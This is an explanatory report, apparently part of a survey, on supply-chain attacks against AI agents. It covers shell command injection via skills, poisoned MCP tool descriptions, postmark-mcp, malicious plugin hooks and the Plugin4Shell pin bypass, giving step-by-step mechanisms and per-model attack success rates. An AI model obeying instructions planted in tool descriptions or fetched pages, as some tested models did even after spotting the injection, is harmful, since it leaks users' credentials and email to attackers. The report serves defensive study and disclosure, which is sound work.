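Flaws in skill authors' own scripts are fewer than flaws in dependencies but much easier to exploit. The researchers built a sandbox that fed a harmless test payload directly into individual skills. The payload worked in 21 of 22 cases involving the authors' own code and in none of 14 involving a dependency. A skill's script receives input directly from the agent, whereas that input may never reach a faulty library function. The researchers chose the 22 cases to cover different types of flaw, so the result is not a success rate for all 315 skills. The test also doesn't show whether an agent would have delivered the payload, because the sandbox did so itself.

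The business-travel skill introduced earlier shows how an agent might, by copying the destination from an approval email into the command that starts the skill. If the attacker has written the destination as `Paris$(whoami)`, a simplified version of that command would be:

```
python3 search.py --city Paris$(whoami)
```

A shell first runs whatever is inside `$(...)`, then inserts the output into the rest of the line. Here it would run `whoami`, which only prints the user's name, and then start the search with a nonsensical city. An attacker would substitute a command that steals the data the skill keeps on disk.

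The skill's own code gives a planted command a second opportunity to run. One of its scripts joins its arguments into a string and passes that string to another shell in nine places, a flaw the reviewers confirmed. Fixing all nine would not reduce the user's exposure to this email, because the commands in SKILL.md bypass the faulty script and call other scripts directly, and the agent's own shell runs the planted command first in any case.

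In 81 of the flagged skills, the instructions in SKILL.md have the agent pass a user's text or outside content to the vulnerable script, which gives an attacker a route to the flaw. The researchers also checked 264 skills with confirmed code flaws and found that 46% read a secret and use the network in the same code, so a single planted command could steal a credential.

### Running the same skills without a shell

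The researchers tested an agent using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on a random sample of 200 flagged skills. They planted a harmless payload in the content the agent had to process. In some trials, they also added an instruction to copy the field unchanged. The payload ran with 97 of the 200 skills.

The result is less damning for the skills than it looks, because manual review had found a real flaw in only 41 of the 97. The other 56 were false alarms with no exploitable path in their code, and the payload had run anyway.

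The researchers showed why with a paired control, running the 97 skills again in the same container under two conditions. In one, the agent's commands went through a shell as before. In the other, the agent had a tool that takes a program's name and a list of arguments and starts the program directly. Without a shell to interpret `$(whoami)`, the program receives those characters as the name of a city.

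The payload ran again with 92 skills when a shell was available and with 10 when it was not. The reviewers had confirmed a flaw in each of those 10, so none were among the 56 false alarms.

Most of the fault therefore lies in how the agent starts programs. Its developers can remove most of this exposure by changing one tool so that it passes arguments directly to the program instead of through a shell. Repairing the skills one by one would leave the exposure in place. Skills that no scanner flags are presumably at risk too, since the shell the agent uses to start a program will run a planted command whatever that program does. Passing arguments directly does not help with the remaining 10, where the skill's own script runs the text it receives. Their authors have to check the input where it enters the script.

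In the trials, the payload ran inside the flawed code of only 10 of the 70 sampled skills with confirmed code flaws. With 31 others, it ran elsewhere, almost always in the agent's shell. The remaining attacks failed because the agent never reached the flawed code, a check in the skill blocked the payload, or a required package was missing. The figure of 10 is a lower bound, since more attacks might have succeeded if all the required packages had been installed.

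The success rate of 97 in 200 is weak evidence about current agents. In a smaller pilot, GPT-4o mini tended to tidy up city names, which removed the payload, but it passed on URLs and dates unchanged. The larger GPT-4o, which the researchers tried on five skills, refused values that were recognisably code. A newer model might well refuse more, and the study tested none of the commonly used agents. Its percentages also come from a single registry in March 2026. The explanation should hold more widely, because a shell interprets `$(...)` the same way whichever model wrote the command.

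### Why an alert is not an exploitable flaw

At the start of the year, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reported a much larger figure for flawed skills, finding at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The paper counted malicious code, careless code and anything that could be dangerous in the wrong circumstances as vulnerabilities. Almost half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity problems, such as asking for more access than they needed or failing to pin their dependencies. An unpinned dependency does harm only if someone later publishes a bad version. Many of the vulnerable Python skills on ClawHub had the opposite problem of dependencies pinned to old versions.

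The scanner searched for suspicious patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then evaluated the results. On a test set of 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its alerts were correct in the sense that people agreed a listed pattern was present. This does not establish that an attacker could exploit the pattern. To check, the team ran only 25 skills, all severe cases in which the scanner was confident, and 18 behaved as predicted.

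Some useful skills are bound to trigger such a scanner. It flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills, which often read credentials and search for sensitive files. When the researchers read 60 of these, about two-thirds looked like legitimate tools. They also classed 5.2% of all skills as probably malicious. That now seems far too high, since Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% as malicious on the same two sites.

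Scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. In 2,887 cases with serious alerts, the researchers then compared the skill with the GitHub project it came from, and just 15 still looked suspicious. Checking whether a skill's behaviour fits the project's purpose is a sensible test for malice, but an honest project can pass it and still contain a dangerous mistake.

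A scanner may also flag a skill's normal use of its own API key as data theft. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, calls this a systematic false positive and asks readers to check each finding against the skill itself.

In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) count a scanner alert as a flaw only if it meets three conditions. The reported behaviour must be part of how the skill works, not a quoted example or a test file, content that the user does not control must be able to influence what the agent does, and the result must go beyond what the user authorised. In a benchmark test, applying these conditions cut the scanner's false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%.

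The team ran its scanner on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. Three analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings, spread over 23 repositories. Popular projects therefore have real flaws too, but at a much lower rate than broad scans suggest. The team rated only 10 of the vulnerabilities as medium or high severity.

Gandhi and colleagues also looked for flaws that arise only when an agent uses several skills together. For example, a backup skill might copy a user's keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill might upload recent files from that folder to a public site. Each skill does its job, but an attacker who gets the agent to run one after the other can publish the keys. The scanner found two such combinations in the same repositories. One linked a skill that retrieves old conversations with another that posts messages to Slack. A registry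 that checks each skill separately would miss both combinations.

### Credentials that skills give away

Programmers often print a value to check that their code works. In an ordinary program, a password printed this way may appear only in the developer's terminal, but a skill's output enters the model's context.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on SkillsMP. They searched the code and instructions for signs of a leak, then ran 3,156 suspect skills in Claude Code with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on its normal task and three times with an attack hidden in the content it read. This left 1,427 skills with suspicious behaviour, and three reviewers checked each one's actions against its stated purpose. They cleared 907, most of which had sent a credential to a service that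 legitimately needed it. Of the remaining 520, they judged 83 malicious and 437 careless.

Printed output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. For example, a Google Workspace skill printed the tokens that give access to the user's account, and the researchers confirmed that an injected instruction could extract them.

These results seem to conflict with the ClawHub study, which confirmed only 22 skills that print a real secret and estimated about 125 more. That comes to roughly 0.3% of the registry, against 2.1% of the SkillsMP sample. Part of the difference comes from method. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, so they could catch secrets that appear only during use, and they counted leaks that happened only under attack. Li and colleagues relied on reading code. The two registries may also differ, and it is unclear from these studies how much each cause contributes.

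Another 107 skills, some of which also printed secrets, had credentials written directly into their files, where anybody could read them. In 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suspect that such assistants spread the habit, but they give no comparable figure for skills without exposed credentials, so the assistants may be just as common in those. Not every exposed credential still works. Holzbauer and colleagues searched 238,180 skills and found 12 credentials that did.

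When authors learned of the problem, most removed the credentials from their own repositories, but the credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made. Deleting a key from the original skill does not disable the key, so the owner also has to revoke it with the service that issued it.

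## Skills and plugins that change after they are approved

A clean scan or review covers only the files as they were at the time. Before an agent uses a component, someone can change the component or a web page that its instructions refer to. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It is widest for plugins that have no fixed version. Red Hat points out that anyone who reinstalls such a plugin gets the current contents of the repository's default branch, the main line of its code. A single malicious commit (a saved change) therefore reaches everyone who installs the plugin until someone removes that commit.

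The security start-up AIR publicised this gap in three disclosures in 2026, the first and third co-written by one of its founders, Niv Hoffman. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of its investors, describes the business as building software supply chain defences for AI.

### A harmless skill with a changeable link

AIR built a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to interview users about their brand and then make them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the file. The skill's instructions were to consult the documentation for Stitch's software kit, treat it as "the ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write the same instructions for a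 new tool that changes often. The only deceptive part was the link to the documentation, which led to a domain that had Stitch's name in it but belonged to AIR.

At first, visitors to that domain got the genuine Stitch documentation. The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR then made the skill look trustworthy. AIR submitted it to a GitHub marketplace with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so anyone who looked it up saw the marketplace's stars. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The scanners it tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, passed the skill because they examined only the files in the package.

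Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with a page of instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. Using these messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents it had reached, some on company accounts.

Nobody had edited the skill in the meantime. A user who compared the installed files with the reviewed ones would have found them identical.

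Others have confirmed parts of this account. Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub, and the skill file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. The Hacker News considers the scanners' blind spot real and notes that the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. But the figure of 26,000 and the company accounts come only from AIR, which ended its report by promoting a managed marketplace for skills.

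In the experiment, AIR got agents to run a script that sent an email address. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the third disclosure, says the experiment "seized control" of the 26,000 agents, which overstates the evidence. A hostile script could have done far more within the limits of each agent's access, but AIR did not demonstrate this on its users' machines.

The attackers behind ClawHavoc had already used this technique, keeping a replaceable payload on a text-sharing site. Anthropic had also warned in its documentation that a skill which fetches outside pages is risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill. AIR's experiment is more useful as evidence of how little effort an attacker needs to acquire the usual signs of trust. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

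### Taking over the repository behind a skill

An attacker can take over an existing skill instead of publishing a new one. Some marketplaces only list links to GitHub repositories, and the user's computer downloads the skill's files from there. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) explains that when a repository's owner renames their GitHub account, anyone can register the old username. An attacker can do so and recreate the repository at the address the marketplace still lists. The next person to install the skill gets the attacker's files, although neither the original author nor the marketplace has changed the skill.

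AIR's second disclosure, *SkillJacking*, concerns takeovers of this general kind. In its later summary, AIR writes that 925 skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers", affecting 134,000 agents. These figures are best read as the reach of a demonstration, because AIR presents the hijacking as something its own research "showed", next to the skill it had planted itself, and mentions no outside attacker or stolen data in the summary. It is also unclear from the summary whether AIR took control of all 925 skills or established that somebody could.

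CraftedSignal's March 2026 advisory supports the mechanism but gives much smaller numbers. It counts 121 skills in seven vulnerable repositories, and the most popular had just over 2,000 downloads. Part of the difference could come from which marketplaces each group examined, or from the ecosystem's growth since March. AIR is the only source for its larger totals.

### Clones that turned malicious later

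Criminals have used the same gap. In August 2026, Zenity Labs uncovered a campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the web-hosting company Vercel. According to TechRadar, the attackers copied existing skills under lookalike names and left the copies harmless until they had collected a respectable number of downloads. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to gather SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, and access tokens for Git and package registries, and to send them these along with details of the machine.

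Unlike in AIR's experiment, the attackers changed the skills' own files, so comparing those files with an earlier copy would have revealed the changes. But anyone who judged a skill by its download count would have been misled, because those downloads were of the harmless version.

The 1.7 million downloads of one family may include repeat downloads by the same user, and some presumably happened before the attackers added the malicious instructions. People who installed the harmless version would have been at risk only if they later fetched the malicious one.

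Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified. Removing a skill from a registry does not delete it from computers where it is already installed, so users have to find and delete it themselves. Zenity also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks, but left empty, so a reviewer would find nothing to object to.

### How a branch name can defeat a pin

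The standard defense against all such changes is to pin the component to its approved version. A marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and records that commit's hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the files and their history. Changing any file produces a different hash. An attacker who takes over the repository can add new commits but cannot alter the approved one, so a pinned plugin should stay as the reviewers saw it.

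This protection depends on the agent installing the commit it requested. In May 2026, AIR found that four widely used coding agents did not check this: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR told the vendors in June and published the flaw on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell.

The flaw comes from the way Git handles names. Git can identify a commit by its hash, which always refers to that commit, or by a branch, a named line of development that the owner can move from one commit to another. A branch can have almost any name, including one that looks like a hash. If a name could refer to either a branch or a commit, Git picks the branch, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on the disclosure.

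Suppose that reviewers have approved a commit whose hash begins with `3f9a` and ends with `c2`. The attack then runs as follows.

1. The attacker gains control of the plugin's repository. They may have written the plugin, stolen a maintainer's account or taken over an abandoned one.
2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is the full hash, `3f9a…c2`, puts malicious code on it and makes it the repository's default branch.
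3. The agent downloads the repository. Git automatically sets up a local branch to match the default one, so the agent's copy now contains the approved commit and a branch named after it.
4. The agent runs `git checkout 3f9a…c2` to obtain the approved commit. Git finds the branch of that name and writes the attacker's files to the disk.
5. The agent reports that it has installed the plugin at the approved commit.

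The marketplace's entry is correct throughout, and the approved commit is still in the repository, so someone who audited either would find nothing wrong.

Gemini CLI had a slightly different version of the flaw. It fetched the right commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for whatever it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead.

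Another check after step 4 prevents this attack. The agent gets the hash of the checked-out commit, for example with `git rev-parse HEAD`, and stops the installation unless it matches the pin. In the example, Git would return the hash of the attacker's commit. The attacker can give a branch any name, but cannot choose a commit's hash, because Git calculates it from the contents. Constantin describes the fix as a single line of code.

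#### How many people were exposed

AIR calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" flaw because an agent can install the substituted code without any action by the user. The user must still have already installed the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository. AIR stresses that caution in choosing plugins does not help, since the flaw affects plugins that an organisation has reviewed and pinned correctly.

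According to AIR's article, GitHub does not accept branch names in the form of a hash, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot needs a plugin hosted somewhere else. A marketplace could block it by listing only plugins on GitHub, although AIR objects that this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support. The restriction would not help users of Gemini CLI, because GitHub allows a branch named FETCH_HEAD.

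AIR's headline refers to "millions of agents affected", which describes how many people use the four programs. Far fewer must have had a pinned plugin from a suitable host, with an owner who might turn hostile, and AIR gives no estimate of that number alongside the claim.

#### The vendors' responses

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. The table shows the position on that date.

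| Agent | Vendor's response | Fixed version | What the vendor's public pages show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | 2.1.179 | A release dated 16 June, with notes that do not mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | 0.146.0 | An entry in the list of changes, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft has released no fix | None | No entry about checking the installed commit |
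| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix a product it is retiring | None planned | Google moved consumer users to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June |

OpenAI's entry is the best outside evidence that the flaw existed, because it describes the check that AIR had found missing. For Claude Code, the version number comes from AIR's account of what Anthropic told it. The release notes list nine changes, such as faster plugin loading, none of which concerns pins. An administrator who relies on release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly.

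Plugin4Shell contradicts GitHub's documentation for Copilot, which described a pinned plugin as immune to changes in the repository's branches. Digital Matters found no CVE for the flaw and no security advisory from any of the four vendors. Many companies use the CVE catalogue to learn which software to update, so they can easily miss a flaw that has no entry.

### Was Plugin4Shell the first of its kind?

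AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". It argues that earlier security work had targeted the model or the agent, whereas this flaw is in how add-ons are distributed.

The obvious objection is ClawHavoc, a campaign Koi had exposed more than seven months earlier, in which attackers reached their victims through a registry of add-ons. AIR could answer that ClawHavoc was an attack, not a vulnerability, because the attackers exploited no software flaw. They uploaded malicious skills to a site that accepted them.

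But the claim is wrong even by that narrow definition. The account takeovers that CraftedSignal described in March depend on a weakness in how marketplaces deliver skills, which is the layer AIR says nobody had examined. AIR's own *SkillJacking* also came before Plugin4Shell. And according to Red Hat's article of August 2026, researchers at PromptArmor had already demonstrated a complete attack on Claude Code with a malicious hook.

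The security company Aikido had found another weakness in how skills are distributed. A language model had invented a software package called react-codeshift, and skills with instructions for agents to run it had spread to 237 repositories. Agents or their users were trying to download the nonexistent package. Aikido's researcher registered the name before an attacker could, so nobody was harmed.

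For Plugin4Shell, it would be easier to defend the more modest claim that AIR found the same check missing from four competing products, in the one mechanism careful organisations relied on to keep approved plugins from changing.

### Updates that add hooks

A plugin can also turn malicious through an ordinary update, without any trick in Git. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, studied updates that add hooks, which are commands a plugin runs automatically. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a useful plugin, waits for people to install it, and then releases a new version under the same name with a malicious hook. The attacker has no other access to the victim's computer, cannot send the model a prompt, and does not need to exploit a programming error.

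The researchers tried this with a test plugin in Claude Code. The user approved the plugin once, before an update added three hooks. Claude Code then loaded the new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval of the new commands.

A model has to read a skill's instructions and act on them, so it may detect a problem and refuse. But the host program runs a hook directly, and the model may get no indication that it ran. Training a model to resist malicious instructions therefore does not protect against a malicious hook.

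The team built a tool called HookPry to measure how widely the attack works. The tool translates one malicious hook into the formats that different host programs use. They ran it 1,000 times across seven host programs and five language models, with ten objectives, including stealing credentials and taking over the machine's computing power. The researchers could confirm that the hook achieved its full effect in 77.0% of the runs. The rate was highest for a host program called Hermes, at 92.5%. The models did not block any of the runs, which is consistent with their having no opportunity to do so.

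These figures assume that the victim has already installed the plugin and received the update. They measure what a malicious hook can do from then on, not the probability that an attacker will succeed against a given user. HookPry also writes plugin names and descriptions so that more people will find the plugins, but the evaluation did not test whether real users would install them.

The Claude Code test used a test repository in the same format as Anthropic's plugin directory, not the directory itself, so the result does not show how often the directory's scans of new versions would catch such an update. In the study, however, Microsoft Defender detected none of the malicious files, and three other automated tools together missed 47.5% of them.

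The researchers argue that agreeing to install a plugin is not informed approval of every command its author may add later. An update can add commands that run at the start of every session with all the user's privileges. The researchers reported their findings to the makers of all the affected programs and were still waiting for replies when they published. A vendor might answer that a user who turns on automatic updates has accepted this risk, as with any other software, but the user has no easy way to see that an update has added such commands. Asking for approval whenever an update adds or changes a hook would be a fairly small demand, though people who see such requests frequently may approve them without reading.

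### What a pin can and cannot protect

Because of the 2026 disclosures, some writers argue that pinning gives users a false sense of security. AIR argues this most forcefully. It says that organisations that review and pin their plugins are doing the right thing, but that Plugin4Shell "quietly nullifies" their work.

Plugin4Shell is a weak argument against pinning, because the flaw was a failure to check the pin and a line of code fixes it. If an agent checks the pin, pinning protects against several of the attacks in this section. Someone who takes over an abandoned GitHub account cannot recreate the approved commit with different contents. A plugin's author cannot add a new hook to a version that people have already approved, and a cloned skill that turns malicious after a few months does not affect users whose copy is pinned to the harmless version.

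Pinning is optional, so many users don't have this protection. A marketplace's catalogue can record a commit hash for each plugin, but if an entry has no hash, users get the latest code. Red Hat's complaint that updates arrive without pinning or a check of their contents applies to these entries.

The landing-page skill better illustrates the limits of pinning. Pinning would have kept the skill unchanged but made no difference, because the malicious instructions were never in it. Pinning has the same limit for any component that relies on something outside its package, such as a remote connector.

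Pinning a skill to one version also keeps users from receiving later security fixes, and many skills on ClawHub already depend on outdated libraries. Someone eventually has to move the pin to a newer commit, and the protection then depends on how well that commit was reviewed. If a marketplace updates its pins automatically whenever an author publishes a new version, an attacker's update will also get a valid pin.

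An organisation can respond to these limits by running its own marketplace. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) describes a commercial product that offers employees public and internal plugins from a single source, fixed to a snapshot that the organisation controls. If the snapshot includes the plugins' files, and not just links to them, an outside author can no longer replace those files through an update or a branch with a misleading name.

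This may also explain an apparent contradiction in AIR's article, which states both that no marketplace can fully fix Plugin4Shell and that customers of AIR's own marketplace were unaffected. A marketplace that sends agents to other people's repositories depends on the agent to check the pin, whereas a marketplace that serves stored copies delivers the plugin without involving the repository's owner.

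A stored copy of a skill does not cover web pages that the skill tells the agent to read. The Hacker News recommends that reviewers check whatever a skill links to as well as the files inside it, repeat the check after any change, and assume that outside instructions will run with all of the agent's access. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) goes further and argues that organisations should treat the agent itself as untrusted code, because anyone who controls what it loads can steer it.

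Rechecking a link has the same weakness as the original review, because the page's owner can change it an hour later or show reviewers a different version. It would be more reliable to reject skills that fetch their instructions while running, and to require authors to include the documentation in the package, where a pin can protect it. The included copy would gradually fall out of date, which is a real drawback for a new tool that changes every few weeks. That is why AIR's instruction to consult the latest documentation looked like good practice.

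## Malicious connectors and poisoned tool descriptions

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let outside developers connect their services to ChatGPT. Each plugin came with a short description that the model used to decide when to call the service. Researchers soon found weaknesses in plugins that MCP servers share today.

That May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT read a web page through one plugin. He had planted text on the page instructing the model to fetch the user's email through a second plugin and send the contents out as part of a web address. Both plugins worked as their developers intended. *LLM Platform Security*, published in September 2023 by Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner, catalogued ways plugins could attack users, the platform and one another, for example by taking over requests meant for another plugin. Salt Security reported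 in March 2024 that flaws in how plugins handled logins could have let an attacker install a plugin on someone else's account.

OpenAI retired plugins the following month, but MCP kept the descriptions written for the model.

### What an agent receives from a server

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the host program asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. In simplified form, the entry for an email tool might look like this:

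```
name:         send_email
description:  Send an email from the company's account.
arguments:    to       address of the recipient
              subject  subject line
              body     text of the message
```

The host adds this text to the model's context. If the user asks the agent to write to a customer, the model chooses the tool and fills in the arguments. The host passes the call to the server, which runs a function whose code the model was never given. The host then adds the function's result to the context too.

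*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a tool description. The server's author can therefore influence the model through the description while the model plans, through the notes on each argument while it fills in the arguments, and through the result after the call.

The function's code is a separate injection point from its description. An attacker can pair an accurate description with malicious code, or a malicious description with harmless code. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a mail skill whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. One version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and another's tell it to copy in a password from the conversation. Both versions use the same code, so a reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell them apart.

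### One line in postmark-mcp

The best-known malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, had an accurate description but malicious code. Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark kept an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published one on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was available there. On 15 September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak used that name to upload a package that Koi found to be a copy of the official code.

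The copy worked, and Postmark says in its statement that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. It contained one new line, which blind-copied every email to an address at the developer's domain. If a company's agent sent invoices or password resets, the developer received those too.

The model could not detect the extra recipient, because it called an email tool and the tool returned only a confirmation that the email had been sent. As with a malicious hook, training the model to resist malicious instructions would have made no difference. Asking the user to approve each email would not have helped either, because the tool's code would have added the recipient after the user approved the call.

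Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour between versions. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The package was then listed in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September. Installed copies kept forwarding email, so Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

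Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily from 300 organisations, but says this is a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, which includes the harmless versions and any repeat installations. Automated mirrors and security scanners also download new npm packages. Postmark's statement doesn't give the number of victims.

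iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* reports that the malicious code arrived two days after the first upload. This conflicts with Koi's account, in which people had relied on the tool for months before it became malicious. Releasing fifteen versions in two days looks more like a quick way to give a new package a history than a trusted developer turning malicious.

In June 2026 OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) listed mcp-server-postgres, an npm package whose name imitated the official connector for Postgres databases. Its installation script ran automatically and sent the computer's name to an outside server, so the attack did not require an agent to connect.

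### Instructions hidden in a description

In *tool poisoning*, an attacker writes instructions for the model into a tool's description. The model reads them when the agent connects, even if it never calls the tool, and the tool's code can be harmless. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the attack in April 2025. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the attack used poisoned descriptions to extract data through Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor.

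Suppose an agent has the email tool above and a weather tool from a different server. The weather tool's description ends with a rule that all outgoing email must go to a relay address for security logging. When the user asks the agent to write to a customer, the model may enter the relay address as the recipient. The legitimate email server then delivers the message to the attacker, even though the agent never called the weather tool.

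An attacker whose server runs on the user's own computer may have little need for tool poisoning, because the server's code can usually read the user's files directly. Tool poisoning is more useful to the operator of a remote server, who has no code on the user's machine and can reach the user's files or email only by getting the model to use someone else's tools.

#### How MCPTox tests for it

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of tool poisoning and uses 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers. In each test case, the agent receives a harmless request, and its context contains the legitimate tools plus one extra tool with a poisoned description. An attack counts as successful if the model calls a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wants. The test records the call the model writes, not whether a theft is completed.

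They used three kinds of attack:

- A fake version of a common tool, such as a clock, tells the model to read the user's SSH key before giving the time. This worked in 36.7% of cases on average.
- A tool that poses as a background security check tells the model to read the key before any file operation. This worked in 26.7%.
- A rule changes one detail of a legitimate action, such as an email's recipient. This was the most effective, at 46.7%, perhaps because the model still makes the call that the user asked for.

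Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused outright more often than any other model, but in under 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, however, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success, although calling a real attacker's tool could be dangerous.

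The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the description. When the team pasted in attack texts from InjecAgent, an older test of indirect prompt injection, almost none worked. Those texts contain only a command, whereas an effective description also includes a condition for following the command and a plausible reason for it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability is fairly good. With reasoning mode on, 41.8% of the attacks succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3-8b, compared with 14.0% with it off, and the larger Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion version was less vulnerable than the 32-billion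 one.

### Results on 2026 models

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in July 2026 and went further by letting the tools run. They gave each agent a benign server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. They then made a harmless request and watched for tool calls that helped the attacker. They repeated this for 45 poisoning scenarios, with eleven popular agent frameworks and once without a framework.

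The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials, but the rate depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
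| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The trials counted as successes differed greatly in severity. In 255 trials (2.8% of the total), the planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's test server. In another 1,067, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The tool only logged the call, but a real attacker would have received its contents.

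The newest Claude models did far better than the older ones, which counts against the idea that capability itself makes a model vulnerable. Mistral's models got worse, from a rate of 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to about twice that for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think each developer's investment in safety training explains more of the differences than model size or age, though they did not test this directly.

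A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model recognised the attack. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time here. The two tests differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that the model often failed to complete the tool calls. The researchers did not measure how well the models performed without poisoned descriptions, so this is unconfirmed. There is better evidence of real resistance for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

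The scenarios are also based on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and the researchers did not adapt them to each model. A determined attacker would try variations, and success rates can differ widely between them. A Chinese or German instruction presented as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of trials, while instructions in invisible characters never worked.

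*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range of success rates. It tested descriptions that redirect or alter the details of a user's request, much like the most successful attack in MCPTox. With only 15 trials per model, these never worked on Claude Opus 4.7, but worked on Grok 4.3 in 93.3% of trials and on Gemini 3.1 in all of them. GPT-5.5's rate was 66.7% in the main test and between 20% and 40% in smaller undefended runs, so differences of that size between models may not mean much, though the gap between 0% and 100% is harder to attribute to chance.

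The frameworks offered little protection. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any of them meant to check tool descriptions. Two did better by accident. Pydantic AI does not register two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios where the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

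### What researchers found on public servers

Poisoned descriptions seem to be rare outside the laboratory. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), Xiaofan Li and Xing Gao examined servers from four public registries and detected 833 vulnerable servers, but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata. At least five of the 18 looked like innocent mistakes. For instance, one email tool's description included an instruction to use another tool to clear a message from the inbox. An author may see this as a helpful hint, but the model can call the wrong tool if another server offers one with the same name.

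These counts are more than a year old, and a server's operator could show researchers a clean description and change it later. Still, the contrast suggests that a user is much more likely to connect a carelessly written server than a poisoned one.

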